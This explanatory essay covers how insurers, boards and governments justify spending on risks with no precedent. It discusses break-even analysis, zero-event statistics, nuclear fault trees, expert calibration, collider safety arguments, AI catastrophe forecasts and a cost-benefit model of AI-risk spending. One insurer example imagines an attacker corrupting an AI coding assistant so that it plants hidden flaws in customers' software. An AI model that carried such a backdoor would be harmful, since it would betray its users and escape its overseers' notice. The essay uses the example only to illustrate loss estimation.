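# How organizations justify spending on risks with no historical precedent

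## What makes a risk unprecedented, and why is spending on it hard to justify?

Organizations usually justify spending on safety by pointing to past losses. A car insurer sets premiums from a count of crashes, and a factory owner considering sprinklers can look up how often factories burn and what the fires cost. Some dangers have no past losses to count because nothing of the kind has ever happened. Insurers, company boards and governments still have to decide how much to spend on them, if anything. Examples include radiological terrorism, engineered pandemics and, more recently, many of the catastrophes that people fear from advanced AI.

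An unprecedented risk is a possible severe event of a kind that has never occurred, though warning signs or partial analogies may exist. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but never seen, and those nobody has imagined. Unprecedented risks are the second group. Somebody has described the event in enough detail to ask how much damage it would do and what might prevent it.

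Carpenter and colleagues take an example from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. In the program's 2024 questionnaire, insurers were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium and a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had taken place, but an insurer could still add up the buildings and workers it covered downwind. The exercise covered only the size of the loss and left out the likelihood of the attack, which is harder to estimate.

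Even a rare risk is easier to handle if it has happened before. When regulators worry that a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. They lack only the probability at a given dose, which trials can estimate. An event nobody has imagined is harder to handle because nobody can name it in a budget. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insurance for advanced AI, reviews catastrophe pricing and gives two examples of what insurers had not considered at all: that a pandemic like COVID-19 could cause losses on cyber and business-interruption policies, and, before September 11, 2001, how large coordinated terrorist attacks could be.

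The borders between these groups depend on how one describes the event. Knight (1921) observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that nothing is absolutely unique, so one can always form a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. For example, a pandemic from a deliberately engineered virus has no precedent, but it belongs to the broader class of pandemics, which have many. Someone asking for money can therefore use the broad description and cite a death toll, while an opponent can use the narrow one and call the danger speculative, without either making a factual error.

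### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

The usual vocabulary for this problem also comes from Knight. He used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too close to unique for anyone to form such a group. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who makes an estimate and may have a view of how far to trust it, but has no record of similar decisions to check it against.

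Grouping many similar buildings lets an insurer treat next year's fires as a more or less fixed cost and charge for them. But Knight conceded that measurable odds make no practical difference to someone facing one isolated case, who acts on a best guess either way. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage went further, inferring a person's probabilities from the bets that person will accept, even when there are no statistics to support them. In their approach, all uncertainty reduces to risk if the bets follow a few rules of consistency.

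*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice in which people break those rules. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion the player does not know. The player bets on a color and wins $100 by drawing a ball of that color. Most people do not care which color they bet on within either urn, but they prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No set of probabilities fits these choices, because if red is less likely in the unknown urn, black has to be more likely there. Ellsberg's evidence was informal questioning, though he cited a nearly identical experiment with similar results. Some people, including Savage himself, stuck to these choices after thinking the inconsistency through.

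The second urn bothers people because their information about it is poor. Ellsberg called this ambiguity, and expected it to be high where information is scanty or unreliable, or where people's expectations differ widely. In practice, ambiguity means uncertainty about the probability itself, as when experts give a range or disagree, and it comes in degrees. The essay *‘We simply do not know’*, on regulation under uncertainty, separates bounded cases, where one can say, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, from pure ones, where one can say nothing about the chance. Most unprecedented risks that reach a budget meeting are probably bounded, but the bounds can be very far apart.

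Ellsberg thought a cautious person in this position would give extra weight to the worst outcome that still looked reasonable. This caution makes buyers more willing to pay for protection, but it also makes insurers want more money to sell it.

### The expected-loss test

The ordinary test for protective spending needs four numbers. Suppose that a disaster has an annual probability p and would cause a loss L. The expected loss is p × L a year. A protective measure costs c a year and cuts the probability by a fraction r, so it removes p × r × L of expected loss each year. The measure is worth buying if

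p × r × L > c.

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, the lowest annual probability at which the measure is worth its cost:

break-even p = c / (r × L).

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a measure costing $200 million a year would halve its probability. The measure pays for itself if the disaster would otherwise have at least a 0.4% chance, or one in 250, of happening each year. At that probability, the expected loss is $400 million a year, and the measure prevents half of it.

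Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the same formula to defenses against a repeat of the September 11 attacks. Such an attack has a precedent, but nobody had a reliable estimate of its annual probability, so they calculated how high that probability would have to be for each defense to break even. A second barrier to guard the cockpit while its door is open, at $13.5 million a year for all US airliners, would break even if the probability were 0.5% a year. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which cost $1.2 billion a year, would break even only if there were more than two otherwise successful attacks every year, a rate that can be rejected as too high even without a reliable estimate.

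The method works when the break-even probability lies outside the range that people seriously believe. If experts put the $100 billion disaster somewhere between 1% and 5% a year, all of them can support the $200 million measure. If their estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, the break-even figure of 0.4% falls inside the range, and the calculation can't settle whether the measure is worthwhile. *'We simply do not know'* likewise argues that break-even analysis can guide regulators when uncertainty is bounded, but not when the possible harms are enormous and nobody can assign them any probability.

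The other inputs are also uncertain. The event has never happened, so the measure is untested against it and r is also a judgment. If the measure cut the probability by 5% instead of half, the break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 4%. The test also uses only average losses. Stewart and Mueller defend this for governments and large corporations, which can absorb a great loss, but an organization that the disaster would bankrupt may sensibly pay more than the average loss would justify.

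### What one can learn from an empty record

Suppose the activity has gone on for 80 years without the disaster. That is some evidence that the risk is low. If the annual probability of the disaster were p, and the same every year, the chance of 80 years without one would be (1 − p)^80. That chance is 5% when p is about 3.7%, and smaller when p is higher.

When an event has never occurred, statisticians can use the rule of three to estimate how high its probability might be. After n trials without the event, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, so 80 years without one gives an upper bound of 3.75% a year. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples above 30 to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. The rule gives only an upper bound. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk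 when Zero Events have been Observed*, imagine a hospital that has moved 100 low-risk patients to ordinary beds without a cardiac arrest. The upper bound is 3%, but the real risk could be zero or very close to it.

The traditional way to get a single best estimate is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first and then updates on the record. After n trials with no events, it estimates the probability for the next trial as 1/(n + 2), as if the record included one extra trial with the event and one without. For 80 years without an event, that gives 1/82, or about 1.2%. Quigley and colleagues prefer a formula that minimizes the largest expected error. Their approximation, 2/(5n), gives 0.5% for the same record.

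The table applies these figures to the $200 million measure. Its last row is a true probability a thousand times smaller than Laplace's estimate.

| Annual probability | Source of the figure | Expected loss removed per year | Chance of 80 empty years if the figure is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | Rule of three (upper bound) | $1.9 billion | 5% |
| 1.2% | Laplace's rule | $610 million | 37% |
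| 0.5% | Quigley and colleagues | $250 million | 67% |
| 0.4% | Break-even probability | $200 million | 73% |
| 0.0012% | A thousandth of Laplace's estimate | $0.6 million | 99.9% |

The measure is worth buying at the first three figures, but at the last it wastes nearly all the money spent on it. The record is little help in telling these cases apart, because 80 quiet years would be expected both at the break-even probability and if the danger were negligible. An empty record can be evidence against a measure, as it would be if r were only 5% and the break-even probability 4%, which is above the rule-of-three ceiling. But it cannot show that a measure is worth buying, because it sets no lower limit on p.

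Laplace's rule does not supply the missing floor, because its 1.2% estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption that an annual chance between 90% and 91% is as likely as one between 0% and 1%. Few people believe that about any catastrophe. *'We simply do not know'* calls the general principle of assuming equal probabilities arbitrary, since having no information about probabilities is no reason to think them equal. The rule also gives implausible results when applied to many risks at once. If none of 100 different disasters has happened in 80 years, it gives each a 1.2% chance a year, and so predicts more than one disaster a year on average.

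Laplace knew that other knowledge could outweigh a count of past events. He reckoned that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 consecutive days. As *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) recounts, he added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would have far more confidence in tomorrow's sunrise than the count alone supports. Knowledge can also lower confidence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old joke that Laplace's rule of succession gives a ten-year-old 11 chances in 12 of living another year and an 80-year-old 81 in 82. Anyone who knows about aging knows that the 80-year-old is in more danger. Likewise, the risk from a technology that grows more powerful each year may rise even as its mishap-free record lengthens. Paté‐Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, notes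 that the sample behind such statistics may be too small and that the system may have changed since people collected it.

Another year without the event lowers the rule-of-three bound only from 3.75% to 3.70%. Lowering it to the break-even probability of 0.4% would take a total of 750 years without the event, and the danger would have to stay constant throughout.

### What insurers, boards and governments need

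Insurers base premiums on expected losses, which are hard to estimate for an event that has never happened. The reinsurer Gen Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, illustrates this with a hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies. Each year about 2% of the customers suffer a contained incident, at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer expects to pay $50 million and can set a rate to cover it. But suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody corrupts the underlying model so that it plants a hidden flaw in all their software. No insurer has a loss record for such an attack. If each policy has a $2 million limit, the insurer can calculate that the attack would cost it at most $8 billion, but it can't calculate the expected loss it needs to set a premium.

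A board of directors can act without putting a price on a risk, but it needs a decision that it can defend later to shareholders, regulators and perhaps a court. Spending on an unprecedented risk is hard to defend even when it is right. If the annual probability of a disaster is 0.4%, a company that does nothing has a 96% chance of avoiding it for ten years. A company that spends $200 million a year on protection raises that chance to 98%. After ten years, the second company has spent $2 billion and most likely has no visible benefit from it.

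A government needs an appropriation, a legislature's permission to spend a stated sum on a stated purpose. Officials therefore have to decide how much to spend on the danger and weigh that against programs whose benefits voters can already see. They may also postpone the decision. *‘We simply do not know’* reports that until 2023, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis told agencies they might defer a decision for lack of data while they studied further, but warned that delay has costs of its own. Watching for the event produces almost no evidence about its probability until the disaster comes, so further study helps only if it produces some other kind of evidence. Paté‐Cornell complains that industry and government have used talk of "black swans" as an excuse for this kind of waiting. She proposes looking for precursors and near misses, events that could have become disasters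 but did not, and estimating the probability from those.

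## How can anyone estimate the chance of something that has never happened?

Estimates of unprecedented risks usually start from something that has happened. Where no reactor has ever melted down, analysts can still use records of pump failures. When they rely on expert judgment, they can check the experts' other predictions. The difficult step is inferring the chance of the disaster itself from this evidence.

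### Fault trees and event trees

In the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission had too little operating experience to say how often a reactor might have a catastrophic accident, so it polled experts. They put the chance at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

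In 1972 the commission began a more serious attempt under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. The study took three years and cost about $4 million. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400. It covered the water-cooled reactors then in commercial use in the United States, which had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the probability of a meltdown is below about 1.5% per reactor-year.

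Rasmussen's team got further by breaking the accident into steps. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether it works. A fault tree gives the probability that one of those systems fails by working backward to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause the failure. Engineers have records for many of these. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. That path to a meltdown has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The team added up all the paths and got 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

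Multiplying the probabilities like this is safe only if the failures are independent or the model includes whatever links them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan, where a tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

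Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it was one of the main complaints when the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. The study's poor handling of common causes made it too optimistic, but it also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made it too pessimistic. The reviewers were certain only that the true uncertainty was larger than stated, though they could not say by how much. They also noted that nobody can prove that a tree includes every route to disaster. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a more confident reply from the electricity industry based on its own reviews, argued that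 the results were too optimistic by at most a factor of four and were probably pessimistic.

In 1979, two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, the accident saved the method. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both were involved in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained a few months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study's trees had identified where to spend money on safety, even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the total risk.

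Later accidents offer a partial check on that total. Raju counts eight commercial reactors worldwide that suffered a significant fuel meltdown in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one in about 1,900. WASH-1400's rate implies fewer than one. But the eight include Chernobyl, whose reactor type the American study did not cover, and three reactors at Fukushima hit by the same tsunami. The United States has had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues derive a range of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year in their NRC report, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016). WASH-1400's figure falls within that range. If it were right, the chance of at least one meltdown in all those years would have been about 17%, so the American record is only weak evidence against it.

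Siu and colleagues reject worldwide accident counts as a basis for regulation because such counts don't account for differences between reactors or for decades of improvements. The objection is fair, but accepting it makes estimates for new designs almost impossible to refute. Raju reports that Westinghouse estimated about one core-damage accident in 2 million reactor-years for its AP1000 reactor. That is more than a hundred times the world's total operating experience by 2012.

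Fault and event trees are more dependable for comparing options than for estimating a plant's overall risk. An engineer can run the same model with and without an extra pump, and many of its errors will affect both results alike. The model can therefore help a company choose between two safety measures, but it is weaker evidence that the plant is safe enough without either.

### Testing the experts

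Where a tree has no failure data, someone has to supply a judgment, and the result depends on who that is. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a way to test experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the questions of interest and some calibration questions from the same field, whose true answers the analyst can check. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the expert is overconfident and gets little or no weight in the combined estimate. Accurate experts with narrow ranges get the most weight.

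The tests suggest that experts need checking. *Expert Elicitation*, an article on 33 applications of Cooke's method between 2006 and early 2015, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison used the same calibration questions that had set the weights, which favors performance weighting. The true answers to the questions of interest would allow a fairer test, but they seldom become available. Researchers therefore use some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them.

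Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared prediction errors across 49 studies, using an equally weighted combination of the experts' median guesses as the baseline. Combining the experts' full distributions, weighted by the experts' performance, improved on that baseline by 58%. Combining the full distributions with equal weights improved on it by 29%, so much of the gain came from asking for ranges and using them properly. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, reports continuing disagreement over whether performance weights are better than equal ones.

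For an unprecedented risk, the larger doubt is whether experts who do well on the calibration questions are also good at estimating the risk itself. A virologist may know how fast existing strains spread and still have little idea how likely somebody is to build a worse one. Twenty calibration questions also cannot show whether an expert who says 1 in 10,000 should have said 1 in 1,000. Cooke's method can identify people who are overconfident about measurable things in their own field, so it is useful for filling in parts of a tree, but much less so for putting a single number on the whole catastrophe.

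### Near misses and worse versions of the past

Organizations can estimate the chance of an accident from near misses. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program takes events at real plants and estimates the probability that each would have led to core damage. If ten such events occur in 1,000 reactor-years, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of damaging the core, the expected number of core-damage accidents is 0.1. That is a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, even though no core was damaged.

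Precursor analysis uses far more of the record than a count of meltdowns does, and it can show a trend. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues found large improvements since Three Mile Island, mainly at second-generation Western reactors, and a recent rate close to what the plants' own models give. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, because the precursor calculation uses parts of those models to work out what would have happened next. Both may therefore miss the same danger.

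Insurers have tried something similar with disasters that did happen. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2021), Gordon Woo of RMS, which builds catastrophe models for insurers, treats history as just one of the ways events could have gone. *Reimagining History* (2017), a report that the London insurance market Lloyd's produced with RMS, examines how past events could have been worse. For example, the wind could have blown onshore during the Fukushima accident, or West Africa could have been at war during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Insurance News adds the example of a 2014 fire at a Melbourne apartment building, which was fed by flammable cladding. Somebody who had asked how much worse that fire could have been might have foreseen the deadly one at Grenfell Tower in London.

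In some of these cases, analysts can also estimate a probability. Weather records show how often the wind blows onshore at Fukushima, so an analyst can say how lucky Japan was. It is harder to estimate the probability of human decisions. RMS's *Reimagining History* (2017) suggests that the WannaCry computer virus might have cost the world ten times as much if it had spread before Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. An insurer can prepare for a loss of that size but can't work out how likely the attackers were to be ready sooner. Such counterfactuals are good evidence that a severe loss is possible, which may be enough for a stress test but not for setting a premium.

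### When nature has run the experiment

Some critics of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, feared that its collisions would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Others had worried that an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might produce "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have always caused the same kind of collisions, many at much higher energies, when they strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, without destroying them. By the rule of three, so many collisions without a catastrophe make the upper bound on the risk minuscule.

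The argument needed revision because, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains, a cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws out fast debris, which is less likely to react with anything, while a head-on collision in an accelerator can leave slow debris behind. A 1999 analysis for RHIC therefore considered cosmic rays colliding with each other in open space. Any dangerous products of these collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them. The analysis used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation.

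In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which had by then been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare. But people can look back only from planets that have survived, so they would see the same history even if such disasters were common elsewhere. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

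In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano defended the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) with three arguments. They argued first that any black hole it produced would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would also be unable to shed its electric charge, which a dangerous black hole would have to do. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. They gave no probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have never published one for black holes at the LHC, though Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

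A physical bound can justify spending nothing more on protection, which the other methods rarely can. But it requires a close natural counterpart, and most feared technologies have none. Wild viruses, for example, mutate constantly, but they are not a close counterpart to engineered ones because nobody is selecting them for use as weapons.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that a decision-maker needs the probability allowing for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

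P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is therefore one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster still happens adds only about one in a billion, so the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

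One in 1,000 is not too high an estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Scientists also make serious errors when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The RHIC analysis of 1999 took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far more than the risk of two in a billion that it reported.

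The correction matters only for very small probabilities. Adding one in a million to WASH-1400's meltdown estimate changes it from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 19,600. But the same study estimated the probability of its worst accident, with 3,300 early deaths, at one in a billion per reactor-year, and the same addition would make that estimate about 1,000 times larger.

An unknown error could mean that the risk is either lower or higher than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that an act as ordinary as dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. There is no plausible mechanism by which it would, they reply, so not dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out.

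A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest term to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in their example would be two in a billion. The correction is a good reason to distrust a tiny number, but it doesn't give a reliable replacement. It is also a reason to pay somebody to check the argument independently or to find a second one, as Giddings and Mangano did. That is often much cheaper than protecting against the disaster.

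### Estimates for AI

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, observes that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are very far from tiny. The problem with these estimates is that they vary widely.

The newest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have forecast past questions accurately. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. Respondents were asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years, and separately about a much smaller disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates from 272 experts who took part in a Delphi process, in which participants give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. The table also includes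 two earlier exercises by the institute. One is a 2022 tournament that Rose Hadshar helped to write up. The other, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

| Source | Event | Who | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
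| Same survey | Same event | Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| Same survey | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median expert; median superforecaster | 62%; 70% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic harm, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years | Expert panel, for each of 18 types of AI risk | At least 10% |
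| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Experts; superforecasters | 12%; 2.13% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned group; skeptical group | 20%; 0.12% |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differ. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The risks surely overlap, and some, such as inequality and unemployment, could cause $100 billion in losses without any single disaster. Even so, the Delphi estimates are hard to reconcile with a 62% chance by 2050 of an event that only has to kill 50 people to count.

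Other differences are real disagreements. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates about 170-fold apart on the same question. The organizers had chosen them because they disagreed, so the gap exaggerates the spread among experts generally. But it survived long discussion, and the participants expected evidence arriving by 2030 to close little of it. In the institute's wider survey program, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the median hides both.

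Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the skeptics' 0.12% is about 0.0016% a year, and the concerned group's 20% is about 0.3%. A protective measure with a break-even probability of 0.01% a year would therefore be worth funding by the concerned group's estimate but not by the skeptics'. Past accuracy can't show which group is right, because even superforecasters have no record on questions that take most of a century to resolve. The forecasts do make it hard to defend treating the probability as zero, since even the skeptics' figure isn't negligible when everyone's life is at stake.

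In 2025 and 2026, researchers also began to build something closer to WASH-1400 for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, breaks a danger into scenarios and first estimates the risk each would pose without AI. For a cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on standard hacking tests. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of annual losses.

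Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts supplied them for the rest. Where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and did so with more confidence, especially at higher levels of AI capability. The human experts disagreed more as the hacking tests got harder. The estimates were therefore weakest for the more capable systems that people worry about most. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but hopes that publishing them will show experts exactly where they disagree.

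More human experts would help, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, reports that few people understand both AI development and the fields in which it might do harm, and that formal elicitation is slow and expensive. Cybercrime is also the easy case, because modelers can estimate the risk without AI from past attacks. SaferAI also intends its method to cover loss of human control over AI systems, where modelers would have no comparable record and nearly every number would have to come from experts.

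## How much spending would a cost-benefit calculation support?

The expected-loss test compares amounts of money, so applying it to a disaster that would kill people requires putting a money value on deaths. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

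Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Researchers can ask them, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on the wage data. For 2021, the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

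Analysts also discount later benefits, partly because money could earn a return in the meantime and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. At an annual discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today. A benefit of $1 million in ten years is worth about $744,000 today at a rate of 3%, and $508,000 at 7%. The same benefit in a century is worth about $52,000 today at 3% and $1,150 at 7%, so whether a distant disaster looks worth preventing can depend on the rate.

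### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies these ideas to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sum might be worth spending to reduce it.

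Jones admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. An earlier study he co-wrote estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. People also gave up the 4% after the deaths had begun, so it is weak evidence of what they would have paid beforehand.

His second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year. But studies of wages and smoke alarms measure risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may not have $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger. The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the whole risk.

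Jones built a model to deal with both problems. A typical person divides income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period of some years, either the disaster happens or the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, which is worth V. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming c now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, and β is the discount on the future. At the best level of spending, another dollar does as much good spent on safety as on consumption. Jones rearranges this condition as

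s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, v, is $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which Jones treats as low values, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best budget is about 1.8% of GDP.

To get fuller results, he has to say how the risk responds to money. He uses the formula

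δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

in which δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. He sets α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, half of it is removable, and a year's GDP would remove half of that half. A whole year's output therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The table shows the best budget for the baseline and for several changes to it.

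| Assumption | Best budget, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
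| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

A longer wait lowers the best yearly budget because the spending has more years to work. As spending becomes more effective, the best budget rises and then falls, because very effective spending removes most of the removable risk at low cost. The best budget is 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, but it drops abruptly to zero if that spending would remove less than about 15%.

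Jones doesn't claim to know any of these inputs, so he also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including initial risks from 0 to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP (more than $310 billion a year for the US) in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

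### Checking the total

Jones's percentages are too high because his model undercounts the cost. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The error is in the units, because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the consumption people give up over ten years as if they gave it up for only one.

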